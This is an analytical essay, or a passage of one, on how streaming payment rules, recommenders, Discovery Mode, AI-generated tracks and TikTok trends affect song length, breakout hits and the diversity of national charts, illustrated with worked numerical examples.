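*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) notes that a play usually counts once it has lasted 30 seconds. Listening beyond that earns nothing extra. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) uses the example of twelve minutes of listening to explain why artists might prefer shorter songs. Those twelve minutes earn four payments if each song lasts three minutes, but only three if each lasts four.

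Ranking may add to the advantage of shorter songs. Suppose listeners have a 10 per cent chance of skipping in each minute of any song. They would finish 73 per cent of three-minute songs and 66 per cent of four-minute songs, so a model that predicts finished plays would score the shorter ones higher even if people liked both equally.

White noise and rain sounds show most clearly that payment rules affect recordings. Some uploaders cut these sounds into tracks of about 30 seconds to collect as many payments as possible from sleeping listeners. In 2024 Spotify began requiring such tracks to be at least two minutes long to earn anything, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy* (2024), so two minutes of noise now earn one payment instead of four.

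With songs, it is harder to separate the effect of payment from that of taste. *The Shapley index* cites Meyn and colleagues (2023) for a fall in average song length of 2.5 seconds a year, and of 10 per cent over five years. The two figures are consistent only if songs were about two minutes long to begin with, so they may come from different periods or samples. A typical hit lasted about two and a half minutes in the early 1960s and more than four minutes by the early 1990s. Hits were already getting shorter before Spotify launched in 2008, so streaming may have sped up the decline but did not start it.

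Hooks also moved earlier in songs. In a study of 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015, Hubert Léveillé Gauvin (2018) found that the average introduction before the singing starts shrank from more than 20 seconds to about 5. TikTok can't have caused this, because the data end before it launched outside China. Spotify didn't reach the United States until 2011, so it could have affected only the last few years of the data.

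Streaming gives musicians a strong reason to keep introductions short. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) reports that listeners skipped a quarter of songs within five seconds and heard only about half to the end. The figures come from a 2014 analysis, and Spotify data from August 2018 confirmed them. If a hook arrives after 20 seconds, many listeners have already skipped the song. Musicians still earn a royalty when a listener skips after 30 seconds, but the skip may count against the song in the ranking.

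*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* mentions that services could pay by the second instead. This would remove the reward for cutting songs short but give uploaders a reason to make them longer, as watch time does on YouTube.

### Sped-up versions

Speeding up a song fits more of it into a clip. At 1.25 times the normal speed, a 15-second video holds almost 19 seconds of the original recording. Pex estimated that more than a third of the songs used on TikTok in 2022 had an altered speed or pitch, though the company sells software for finding altered copies and so benefits from a high figure.

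Changing the speed of recorded songs is a much older practice than TikTok. DJ Screw made slowed-down mixes in Houston in the 1990s, and a Norwegian duo called Nightcore released sped-up dance tracks in the early 2000s. TikTok made it easy for many people to use one person's altered version in their own videos, and labels responded by releasing official sped-up versions that earn royalties on streaming services. These releases are good evidence that labels adapt to TikTok, but they don't show that musicians are writing faster songs.

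### A clip edit or a playlist version?

Suppose a small label signs the Recife band and can afford to promote only one version of the accordion song. It has to choose between a clip edit that opens with the loudest accordion passage and a playlist version that starts gently and keeps an even volume, which suits people who are cooking or studying.

Suppose a label has two versions of a song, a clip edit with a loud opening and a playlist version, and expects a Spotify playlist to play either one 40,000 times (all the numbers are invented). Three quarters of these listeners skip the clip edit within 30 seconds because of its loud opening, while only a quarter skip the playlist version that early. But only the clip edit could start a trend on TikTok, where each video gets 1,000 views and every 200 views lead to one paid play on Spotify.

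| | Clip edit, no trend | Clip edit, trend | Playlist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Spotify plays from TikTok viewers | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Paid plays from the playlist | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Total paid plays | 10,500 | 60,000 | 30,500 |
| Royalties at 0.35 cents a play | $37 | $210 | $107 |

If p is the chance of a trend, the clip edit earns as much as the playlist version on average when

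10,500 + 49,500p = 30,500

which gives a p of about 0.40. Below that, the playlist version is the better choice. A label with a hundred songs can afford to gamble on trends because a few successes will pay for the failures, while a band with one song may prefer the safer version.

The rate of 0.35 cents is only a rough guide, and the table leaves out any payments from TikTok itself. Rates vary widely between services, and Houghton (2026), in *NMPA Shares Stream Rates For Spotify, Apple, YouTube, Amazon*, calls the gap in what songwriters earn from a million plays "enormous".

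In practice, the label would probably release both versions, since a second edit costs little.

### The 1,000-stream threshold

Since 2024, a track on Spotify has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to make cheating harder.

At 0.35 cents a stream, a musician loses about $3.50 a year on a track just below the threshold. That is unlikely to stop anyone from recording a song, but a band with a hundred songs at 900 streams each would lose $315 a year.

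Spotify defends the rule by saying that tracks above the threshold receive 99.5 per cent of all streams and that each of them earns more as a result. According to Hypebot's *Spotify confirms royalty changes, predicts $1B more for (some) artists*, Spotify estimates that the rule redirects $40 million a year. Removing 0.5 per cent of streams from the pool raises payments to the remaining tracks by about 0.5 per cent, so a song with a million streams would earn only roughly $18 more.

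Critics say Spotify's 1,000-stream rule puts small and emerging artists at a disadvantage. Spotify replies that critics misunderstand the rule and that it targets short clips and accidental uploads, among other things, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*. *Spotify Lawsuit Says Algorithms Squeeze Small Artists* (Keller, 2026) reports a lawsuit filed in June 2026 under Connecticut trade law over the threshold and the way Spotify counts streams and saves.

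The threshold changes who gets paid, but it doesn't directly change what Spotify recommends.

### Discovery Mode

Artists and labels can pay to influence Spotify's ranking through Discovery Mode. They pick songs to promote, and Spotify makes them more likely to appear in some personalised listening. In return, Spotify keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties from those songs' streams in those settings. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*, these are radio, autoplay, and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre mixes.

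Spotify doesn't publish the size of the boost. If it multiplied a song's score by 1.1, a promoted song with a score of 0.50 would rise to 0.55 and overtake an unpromoted song with 0.54. The listener would then hear a song that the model predicted they would like slightly less.

The commission applies to every stream in these places, including those the song would have had anyway. An artist who keeps 70 per cent of each payment therefore needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many streams there to break even. A song with 10,000 streams would need about 4,300 more, or fewer if new listeners went on to play it from their own collections, where Spotify takes no commission.

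The gain also depends on what other artists do. If only one of ten similar songs joins, it can take plays from the other nine. If all ten join, their order stays the same and they all earn 30 per cent less. Each artist may still feel obliged to join to avoid falling behind.

The Recife band could not use Discovery Mode for its first release. An artist needs at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs, and each song must have been out for at least 30 days. The scheme might help moderately popular musicians compete with stars, but it can't introduce an unknown band to listeners.

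Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the secret payments that record companies once made to radio stations to play their songs. The Recording Academy (2021), which runs the Grammy Awards, called on Spotify to reconsider the program, and the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers sent the company an open letter. In November 2025 a subscriber sued Spotify. Her complaint, *GENEVIEVE CAPOLONGO v SPOTIFY* (2025), alleges that she kept hearing major-label tracks in "personalized" playlists that had little to do with her listening habits.

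Spotify called the suit "nonsense". In a statement carried by Rolling Stone India, it said that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays or affect playlists made by editors, and that the company discloses it in the app and on its website. Spotify's *Discovery Mode Self-Serve Terms and Conditions* state that the scheme guarantees neither streams nor a place on any playlist, but an artist who pays for a better chance of being played is still paying to influence the ranking.

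On 30 April 2026, a federal judge sent Capolongo's case to private arbitration and dismissed the claims on behalf of other subscribers, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports. The judge based the ruling on the terms of use that Capolongo had accepted and did not decide who was right. Her experience is also weak evidence about Discovery Mode, since a recommender with little data on someone's taste may suggest Drake and Justin Bieber without any payment.

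Measuring the effect on diversity would require comparing the same listeners' recommendations with and without the boost. Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found very little sustained public research on how recommendation systems affect music markets.

### Commissioned background music

Liz Pelly's book *Mood Machine* (2025) describes Perfect Fit Content, a Spotify programme for filling playlists more cheaply. Pelly interviewed former Spotify employees and read internal messages about the programme. Production companies supplied inexpensive tracks, often under invented artist names, and Spotify encouraged its editors to put them on playlists for sleeping, studying or relaxing. Musicians who made these tracks typically received a one-off fee and gave up the rights to the recordings.

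When similar reports appeared in 2017, Spotify denied ever creating fake artists. It said it paid royalties on all tracks and owned none of the music. These statements are compatible with Pelly's account, in which outside companies own the recordings and accept lower royalties.

Background music suits a recommender that counts finished plays, because people who are asleep or working rarely skip tracks. Demand for background music predates Spotify. The company Muzak was piping music into workplaces in the 1930s, and people have long played records while doing other things.

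Commissioned music can make a playlist look more varied than it is. If five composers record a hundred tracks under fifty names, in equal shares, the effective number of artists is 50 by name but 5 by composer. Pelly's reporting is good evidence that the programme existed and that cost influenced what editors picked, but it does not show how much the programme changed what people heard overall.

### Machine-generated tracks

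Software can now produce this kind of music without a composer. The best public figures come from Deezer, which has run a detection tool since early 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on the busiest days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

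If 2 per cent of streams go to generated tracks and 85 per cent of those are fake, real listeners' plays of generated tracks make up only 0.3 per cent of all streams. The estimate is rough. Deezer's detection tool may miss some tracks, and Deezer sells the tool to other companies. Deezer also leaves the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so their share of plays might be higher on a service that recommended them.

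Generated music has already spread through Spotify's recommendations. In the summer of 2025, the project The Velvet Sundown posed as a human band and collected millions of streams in a few weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that the project's songs appeared in Discover Weekly and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers.

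Many people probably have fully generated tracks in their libraries without realising it. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. Yet Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that almost 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one. If each person had 1,000 saved tracks and the generated ones were spread at random, one generated track in 1,200 would produce this figure. The survey and the library data also cover different people.

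In most streaming fraud, someone uploads thousands of tracks and uses bots to play them, which claims part of the royalty pool and leaves less for everyone else. Generated music makes this easier because fraudsters can spread the plays over so many tracks that none looks suspicious. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) cites the case of a North Carolina musician whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with streaming fraud aided by AI.

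Spotify's 1,000-play threshold for royalties limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays. A million plays spread over 10,000 tracks earn nothing because each track gets only 100, while the same million over 1,000 tracks can just qualify. But *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a low threshold has no effect on fraudsters whose most profitable plan already gives each track more plays than that. Spotify also charges labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming.

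### Platform rules in 2026

Spotify has rules on spam and artist identity. *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 50 million low-quality or spam tracks from recommendations over the previous year. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) reports that it deleted 75 million tracks altogether. That figure may not be new, since Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* reported the same total in September 2025. Not all spam is generated by AI, since it also includes duplicates and artificially short tracks.

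In August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose name and pictures appear to show a realistic but non-existent person. By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of recommendations by editors and algorithms, though their followers may still get their songs. The badge concerns the artist's identity, not how the music was made, so two tracks from the same software can be treated differently if one appears under an invented singer and the other under a real producer's name. For the music itself, Spotify relies on artists to say in the credits how they used AI.

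McNeal writes that YouTube Music introduced AI labels in 2026. YouTube as a whole has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content since 2024, and TikTok has had a similar rule since 2023. The two platform-wide rules are mainly meant to prevent deception, and they don't stop a popular video from spreading just because AI generated its soundtrack.

Deezer restricts generated music more than TikTok, Spotify or YouTube does. It labels fully generated albums, excludes the generated tracks it detects from all recommendations, and plans to let users remove them from search results by the end of 2026. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that in July Deezer began deleting generated tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

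### Why a larger catalogue need not mean more varied listening

Uploads can double a catalogue while adding little to the variety people hear. Suppose a service has 100 songs with equal numbers of plays, so the effective number of songs is 100. It then adds 100 generated songs, which share 2 per cent of plays equally. The effective number rises only to about 110. If most of those plays come from bots, and real people give the new songs just 0.3 per cent of their listening, the effective number based on human listening is about 102. The effective number of styles may not rise at all, since the new songs could all be soft piano music.

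A larger catalogue can make it harder for an unusual song to reach anyone. A recommender retrieves only a few hundred candidates for each listener, and the Recife song now competes with thousands of generated accordion tracks as well as other bands. Spam filters could therefore make listening more varied even as they shrink the catalogue. They could also reduce variety if they misclassify unfamiliar human music as spam.

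Album charts give some idea of what happened as catalogues grew. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) measures chart diversity by dividing the number of different albums that appear in a year by the number of available places. In the United States and Germany, this ratio rose from about 0.075 in 1990 to 0.2 in 2014–15, which on a weekly top 100 means going from about 390 albums a year to 1,040. The average album's stay fell from about 13 weeks to 5, so charts were changing faster well before Billboard added streams to its American album chart.

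The study found that streaming then had a negative effect on chart diversity, even though listeners could choose from far more music than any record shop sold. Some of this probably comes from how charts count. In 1990 they counted an album purchase once, however often the fan played it, but now they count a fan's streams every week the fan keeps listening.

*Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024) found that songs on Billboard's singles chart have moved towards two extremes, with some disappearing after a single week and others staying for months or years. Another group leaves after 20 weeks because Billboard then removes songs that have fallen below 50th place. The one-week songs increase the number of different titles on the chart, though many may just be tracks from stars' new albums.

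## Regional hits and global breakouts

Some songs that now spend months on the charts began with a few thousand listeners or had been out for years before most people heard them. People usually mention these songs when they say an algorithm made a hit.

A regional hit is a song that is popular in one country, or in several countries that share a language or a border, but little known elsewhere. A global breakout happens when a regional hit quickly gains large audiences in several parts of the world. In a revival, an old song finds far more listeners than it has had for years. If the Recife song caught on across Brazil and then in Portugal, it would still be a regional hit, because the two countries share a language. If it also caught on in Germany and Japan within a few months, it would be a global breakout.

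### "Plastic Love" on YouTube

The Japanese singer Mariya Takeuchi released "Plastic Love" on an album in 1984 and as a single in 1985. The single reached number 86 in Japan and sold about 10,000 copies. The song belongs to city pop, a polished style from Japan's boom years. City pop later gained a small following abroad among fans of vaporwave and future funk, two online genres that rely on samples of old records.

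In 2017 a YouTube account called Plastic Lover uploaded an eight-minute fan-made version that looped parts of the song. YouTube recommended it widely, and by early 2021 it had more than 55 million views. The Japan Times (2018) called it the biggest Japanese musical breakthrough in the West that year.

YouTube has not explained why its software favoured this upload, but the upload's length may have helped. The original lasts 4 minutes 53 seconds. If people play the same share of each version, the longer one gets 64 per cent more watch time per click. Under the watch-time formula that YouTube's engineers described in 2016, it could match the original with 39 per cent fewer clicks.

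The photographer Alan Levenson offers another explanation, that people responded to the picture. The upload used his portrait of Takeuchi from a different single. "YouTube is like a thumbnail operation," he told Pitchfork, in an interview quoted by Kotaku Australia. Both explanations could be true, because a striking picture can raise the click rate while a longer song raises the viewing time.

Listeners spread the song further by making remixes, covers and English lyrics. According to an essay from Vassar College, the upload drew millions of English-speaking fans to city pop, partly by accident, and many were upset when a copyright complaint removed it. The song was not officially on streaming services until November 2020, so Spotify had little chance to start the revival. In 2021, a vinyl reissue sold 14,000 copies in Japan in its first week, more than the original single had sold in total.

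Nobody outside YouTube knows how often the site showed the video to people who had no interest in Japanese music, or how many of them clicked. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the recommender created the demand or reached people who already liked similar music.

### "Old Town Road" on TikTok

"Old Town Road" started with almost no audience. Lil Nas X, a rapper from the Atlanta area, bought the instrumental online for $30, released the song independently in December 2018 and promoted it with memes. Later that month, TikTok users began setting short videos to the song in a trend called the "Yeehaw Challenge".

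TikTok's ranking probably helped the song in the same way it helps any popular sound, by giving each video in the challenge its own chance of reaching a large audience. There is no public evidence that TikTok favoured the song itself.

The song then spread well beyond the app. Radio stations that wanted to play it had to download the audio from YouTube. In March 2019, the song entered the Hot 100, Billboard's main American singles chart, at number 83, and Columbia Records signed Lil Nas X. The song also reached number 19 on Billboard's country chart before the magazine removed it for not fitting the genre. The removal started a public argument and brought the song more attention. A remix with the country singer Billy Ray Cyrus came out on 5 April.

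The original version of "Old Town Road" reached number one before the remix had its first full week, so the remix can't explain the song's rise. It may well explain why the song stayed at number one for 19 consecutive weeks. TikTok's contribution is harder to isolate, because the memes, the record deal and the argument over country music all came within four months.

YouTube's recommender also influenced how the song sounds. YoungKio, the Dutch producer of the instrumental, had never heard of Nine Inch Nails until YouTube suggested the track of theirs that he sampled.

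### "Sweater Weather" on Spotify and Apple Music

"Sweater Weather", by the Californian band The Neighbourhood, was a moderate hit after its release in 2013, reaching 14th place on the Hot 100. In 2019 it was still outside Spotify's 1,000 most-streamed songs of all time, but in 2020 it went viral on TikTok. It is now in Spotify's all-time top ten, according to Dalla Riva in *The Algorithm Giveth and The Algorithm Taketh Away*. On the all-time list that Apple Music published for its tenth anniversary, the song was 154th.

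TikTok alone can't explain this difference, since people who saw the videos could look the song up on either service. Dalla Riva, who works on personalisation for a music streaming company, thinks the main cause is that Spotify's recommender kept playing the song to more people. A feedback loop could have a large effect of this kind. If each play leads, through recommendations, to r further plays on average, and r is less than 1, then

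total plays = first plays × (1 + r + r² + …) = first plays / (1 − r)

Suppose TikTok sends 100 million plays to each of two services, and each play there leads to an average of r more through recommendations (the numbers are invented). The total is 200 million plays if r is 0.5 and 500 million if r is 0.8. The same trend can therefore produce very different numbers of plays on two services whose recommenders differ only moderately.

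This remains an inference, because neither company has published how many of the plays came from recommendations. The services' listeners also differ in income and location, and only Spotify has a free version. Early plays are a less likely explanation. "Sweater Weather" came out two years before Apple Music launched, but it was still outside Spotify's top 1,000 six years after its release.

"The Night We Met" by Lord Huron is 18th on Spotify's all-time list, "Every Breath You Take" by The Police is 39th and "505" by Arctic Monkeys is 89th, but none of them is in Apple Music's top 1,000. Dalla Riva suspects that Spotify leans towards relaxed indie and alternative rock that people can leave on in the background. But the two services share five of their top ten songs, including the top two.

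Ranks can also make a gap look bigger than it is. The song in 89th place on Spotify has just over 2.4 billion plays, about a fifth fewer than the song in 18th place, which has just over 3 billion.

### "Harness Your Hopes" and Autoplay

The American indie band Pavement recorded "Harness Your Hopes" in the 1990s, left it off an album and released it on an EP in 1999. A reissue in 2008 made it a minor favourite among fans. By 2020 it was the band's most popular song on Spotify, with over 28 million plays, 7 million more than their hit "Cut Your Hair". Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side “Harness Your Hopes” Pavement’s Top Song* traces the song's rise to a change in a default setting.

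In January 2017, Spotify turned on Autoplay by default. The feature plays similar music when the songs a listener has picked run out. Glenn McDonald, a data specialist at Spotify, later found that plays of "Strange", an obscure song by the band Galaxie 500, had jumped that month. Autoplay played the song often because the software had classified it as similar to a lot of other music.

The evidence for Pavement is less direct. Archived copies of the band's Spotify page show that "Harness Your Hopes" was not among its popular tracks until 2017, when it entered the list at the top. Spotify confirmed to Stereogum what McDonald had said about "Strange", but did not comment on how Autoplay had affected Pavement. The timing and the similarity between the two cases make Autoplay a likely cause.

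Listeners then brought the song to cafés and bars, made it popular on other streaming services and started a small trend with it on TikTok. American Songwriter's *How Pavement’s “Harness Your Hopes” Unexpectedly Became Their First Gold Record* reports that it eventually became the band's first gold record.

Damon Krukowski of Galaxie 500 noticed that "Strange" is faster and louder than most of the band's songs, with a more regular beat. When Pavement's singer, Stephen Malkmus, heard "Harness Your Hopes" in a bakery, he at first took it for the Rolling Stones. If Autoplay picks the song in each band's catalogue that most resembles other bands' songs, listeners could hear a wider range of artists but a narrower range of sounds.

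Two songs are far too few to test this idea. Malkmus also thinks leaving the song off the album was a mistake, so the software may simply have given a good song the audience it should have had.

### Hyperpop, a genre with its own playlist

McDonald also helped spread hyperpop, an exaggerated style of electronic pop that began in a small online scene. McDonald's job at Spotify included using software to group artists into genres and naming those genres. In 2018 McDonald added "hyperpop" to Spotify's genre data. The following year Spotify launched a playlist called Hyperpop, run by senior editor Lizzy Szabo. Musicians from the scene, including the duo 100 gecs, later picked songs for it as guests.

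Software helped identify the scene, but people named it and chose the songs. The playlist gathered artists whom new listeners would otherwise have had to discover separately. It also gave musicians a name they could adopt or reject.

The playlist helped make hyperpop better known, but nobody can say how far the style would have spread without it. The musicians already had fans, and some might have become famous under another label. By the end of 2023, McDonald and colleagues had named 6,291 genres, so naming a genre is not enough to start a movement.

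The effect on diversity is uncertain too. A playlist can introduce people to a style they didn't know existed. It can also lead musicians to imitate the songs already on it, which would make the genre less varied.

### Hits at home and abroad

"Love Nwantiti", by the Nigerian singer CKay, had two years of regional success before it became a global hit. CKay released it in August 2019. A remix with the Nigerian singer Joeboy and the Ghanaian singer Kuami Eugene followed in February 2020 and did well in Nigeria, North Africa and the Middle East. In 2021 a dance routine by Tracy Joseph spread on TikTok, where people used the song in more than three million videos. "Love Nwantiti" reached number one in several European countries that autumn, and in May 2022 it became the first African song to pass a billion streams on Spotify.

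TikTok's ranking may have shown the dance to people who had never looked for Nigerian music. But clubs in Europe had already played the song, and CKay had released versions for particular markets. The version that became a hit in Germany, Italy, Austria and Denmark was a North African remix with the Moroccan rapper ElGrandeToto. It is unclear how much of the success came from TikTok and how much from these versions.

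The remixes also affect comparisons between countries, since France and Germany appear to have had different hits if researchers count each version separately.

Eslabón Armado, a band from California, recorded "Ella Baila Sola" with the Mexican singer Peso Pluma and released it in March 2023. The song belongs to regional Mexican music, a family of styles with large audiences in both the United States and Mexico, so the line between a regional hit and a global breakout was never very clear. It became the first regional Mexican song to reach the top ten of the Hot 100, where it peaked at number four.

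The band had already won Billboard Music Awards in 2021 and 2022, so it was known before this song reached any recommender. Spotify could easily have recommended the song to people who played other Spanish-language hits, and short videos could have brought in other listeners. But chart positions don't show which platform came first, and people often call the song "viral" without figures that would settle this.

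A song can also dominate its home chart for months and have much less success in most other places. "Choosin' Texas", by the American country singer Ella Langley, came out in October 2025 and had spent a record 30 weeks at number one in the United States by the end of November 2026. It also topped the charts in Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, so it is better described as a regional hit across the English-speaking world than as a purely national one. The table compares its highest positions with those of "Love Nwantiti".

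| Chart | "Love Nwantiti" | "Choosin' Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 14 (Nigeria) | 1 (United States) |
| Britain | 3 | 1 |
| Australia | 8 | 1 |
| Norway | 1 | 5 |
| Netherlands (Single Top 100) | 1 | 10 |
| Sweden | 4 | 11 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 25 |
| Billboard Global 200 | 2 | 2 |

Both songs reached number two in the world, though they were popular in different places. "Love Nwantiti" peaked at 26th in the United States. Its position in Nigeria dates from October 2021, more than two years after the song's release, so that position probably understates how popular the song had been at home.

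The Global 200 adds up streams and sales from all countries, so a huge audience in one large market can put a song near the top. The effective number, a diversity measure from ecology, can show how widely a song has spread. Suppose one song gets 70 per cent of its plays in a single country and 10 per cent in each of three others, while another gets equal numbers of plays in ten countries. The effective number of countries is 2.6 for the first song and 10 for the second. If their total plays are the same, they rank equally on a global chart.

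### The songs that failed

These cases are famous because the songs succeeded, so they can show that a breakout is possible but not what makes one likely. Thousands of other songs have had a dance, a striking thumbnail or a place in Autoplay, and hardly anyone has written about the ones that never broke out.

Chance alone can also produce a few worldwide hits. Suppose 100,000 obscure songs each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming one. About five will succeed, and the chance that none will is less than 1 per cent. Journalists could find a good story behind each of the five, even though nothing set them apart from the other 99,995. To find out whether dances help, researchers would have to compare all the songs that had a dance with similar songs that did not.

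In *I've Heard This Before*, Matos, Galuppo and colleagues (2024) studied a group of revivals rather than a single case. From 1,989 songs on TokBoard, a website that tracked the popularity of songs on TikTok, they selected singles released by September 2016, which they took as TikTok's launch date. They added others that news reports or TikTok itself had described as revivals. After they removed songs with too little data, 30 remained.

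The team asked whether a song's popularity on TikTok helped to predict how often people searched for it on Google over the next few days. It used a method called Granger causality, which compares two predictions. One uses only past searches. The other adds past popularity on TikTok:

g(t) = a₁g(t − 1) + a₂g(t − 2) + … + b₁k(t − 1) + b₂k(t − 2) + … + error

Here g(t) is the number of searches on day t, k(t) is the song's popularity on TikTok, and the a's and b's are weights the method estimates from the data. If the second prediction is clearly more accurate, TikTok popularity contains information about later searches that earlier searches do not.

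The second prediction was better for ten of the 30 songs, and Matos and colleagues conclude that TikTok revived a third of them. So TikTok had no clear effect on searches for most of these old songs, even though they were already popular on the platform.

A third may still be too high. The team counted a result as positive if it would occur by chance less than 10 per cent of the time, so about three of the 30 songs should pass even if TikTok had no effect. They also tested look-back periods of one to five days. If they kept the best of the five results for each song, and the five were independent, each song would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of a false positive, or about 12 songs in total. The true figure would be lower because the five tests overlap heavily, but the result is still much weaker than it looks.

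The method also can't rule out a common cause. If a song appears in a television series, people might make TikTok videos with it on Monday and search for it on Tuesday. TikTok popularity would then predict the searches without causing them. Search data also don't measure how often people stream a song.

For the ten positive songs, the team also fitted a model that Frank Bass devised in 1969 to describe how people adopt new products:

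new listeners = (p + qB) × (1 − B)

B is the share of eventual listeners who have already heard the song, p is the rate at which people find it independently, and q is the strength of imitation. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 per day, 1 per cent of the eventual audience hears the song on the first day. Once half of the audience has heard it, the rate is 10.5 per cent a day. The researchers checked the curves by eye and found that the model fitted both the TikTok and the Google data well. This suggests that imitation played a part in both cases, but many kinds of fad produce a similar curve.

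Evidence from larger samples is therefore less dramatic than the famous cases. This fits the studies of Universal's withdrawal from TikTok, which found that the platform's average effect on streaming was at most a few per cent.

### National charts grew further apart

*Cultural Divergence in popular music* (Bello and Garcia, 2021) found that Spotify's daily top 200 charts in 39 countries became less alike between January 2017 and June 2020. A few worldwide hits could still give the impression that everyone now listens to the same songs.

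There were good reasons to expect streaming to make listening more alike across countries. A song can reach every country at almost no extra cost, and listeners can see what is popular elsewhere. Spotify's global Top 50 playlist had more than 15 million followers. In an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), popular songs became even more popular when people could see which songs others had picked.

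Bello and Garcia first measured variety with the same ratio as the study of album charts, different titles divided by chart places, but applied it to all the countries together. If ten countries have the same 200 songs, variety is 200/2,000, or 0.1. If they have no songs in common, it is 1. They combined this approach with a measure that also takes account of how the songs sound:

diversity = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different songs

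Each p is a song's share of all chart places, and d is the distance between two songs in features such as tempo, loudness and energy. The result is the average difference in sound between the songs in two chart places picked at random. Replacing a dance hit that charts in ten countries with a different but nearly identical dance hit in each country would greatly increase variety but hardly change this measure.

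Both measures rose from 2017 until about the start of 2020 and then levelled off. More artists and record labels had songs on the charts too. The average label had 5.88 charting songs in early 2017 and about one fewer in early 2020. The number of artists grew fastest at the top of the charts, but artists in the top ten sounded more alike than those lower down.

As their charts drifted apart, the countries fell into three groups: most Western countries, Latin America together with Spain, and Asia together with Brazil. Charts became more similar within each group and less similar between groups. This suggests that a hit from Mexico City had a better chance in Madrid than in Berlin. Brazil's grouping with Asia is odd, and may partly reflect early Spotify users there who liked American music.

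Overlap between countries' charts can fall without people playing more local music. If Polish listeners replaced American songs with Korean ones and Italians replaced them with Spanish ones, the two countries' charts would diverge, but neither would include more local songs. However, Bello and Garcia cite separate work by Way and colleagues (2020), who found that Spotify users' preference for artists from their own country was growing worldwide.

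### Did Spotify's recommender drive countries apart?

Spotify charts in different countries began to diverge two years before the service made its recommendations more personal in March 2019. A recommender that takes account of a listener's country could make charts diverge, but the divergence also appeared on the iTunes charts, which count purchases from a download store. In the 16 countries with data from both, the two trends were very similar, though the divergence kept growing on iTunes after it had stopped growing on Spotify.

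This makes it unlikely that Spotify's software was the only cause. The comparison doesn't fully rule out the software's influence, since people may buy songs they first heard on Spotify, and both services were using more recommendations and adding more music.

It is unclear whether a recommender would increase or reduce listening to local music. In a simulation by Lesota and colleagues, a neural network reduced the share of music from listeners' own countries, while an older method hardly changed it. Human editors, by contrast, can favour national artists, as they do in Spotify's New Music Friday playlists, according to research by Aguiar and Waldfogel that Bello and Garcia cite.

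Changes in who uses Spotify could also matter, because people who joined later tend to like local music more. To limit this problem, the researchers left out 20 countries where Spotify was less established. They think the best explanation is a change in supply, since tastes usually change too slowly to explain such a quick shift. Cheap recording and distribution let far more musicians release songs. Record labels are bad at predicting hits, so some of the songs they would once have rejected become popular, and many of these appeal mainly to listeners nearby. This supply explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

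### How global hits survive on diverging charts

A chart has room for both regional and global hits, so the famous breakouts are consistent with this trend. The table uses a hypothetical example of ten countries, split into two regions of five, where each country has a 200-place chart. It shows what happens if regional hits replace 20 global hits on every chart.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
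| Songs on all ten charts | 40 | 20 |
| Songs on all five charts of one region only, per region | 60 | 80 |
| Songs on one national chart only, per country | 100 | 100 |
| Songs shared by two countries in the same region | 100 | 100 |
| Songs shared by two countries in different regions | 40 | 20 |
| Different songs on all the charts together | 1,160 | 1,180 |

The charts have diverged, although no country has more purely national hits than before. There are still 20 songs that everybody knows.

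Comparing countries two at a time can hide changes in the number of these global songs. In the example, the average overlap between two countries falls by only 17 per cent, while the number of songs that all ten share falls by half. Bello and Garcia therefore borrowed another measure from ecology, zeta diversity, which counts the songs that groups of two to twenty countries have in common. A higher value means more overlap, so zeta diversity falls as the charts become more diverse.

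Overlap fell for groups of every size. The published regression implies a drop of about 2 per cent a month, or more than half over the whole period. Bello and Garcia conclude that most of the divergence occurred because global hits became rarer. Their figures support this only weakly, because overlap fell at a similar rate in small and large groups. But they do show that both regional and global hits became rarer, though global hits still occurred.

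Global hits can hold few places on a country's chart and still get a large share of the plays. If each of the 20 remaining global songs in the example gets a million plays a week in a country, and each of the other 180 songs on its chart gets 100,000, the global songs fill a tenth of the places but receive 53 per cent of the plays. Researchers who count places would therefore describe the chart as mostly regional, even though about half the songs a typical listener hears might be global hits.

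The data end in June 2020, before "Love Nwantiti" and "Ella Baila Sola" became hits abroad and while TikTok was still growing quickly. They can't show whether national charts have since diverged further or started to converge again.

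## Can one account cover all three platforms?

Someone could read the national charts as evidence that recommenders spread listening out, because countries' charts have drifted apart, or that they concentrate it on a few stars, because the remaining global hits may still get half the plays. Both readings assume that recommendation has the same effect on music wherever it is used.

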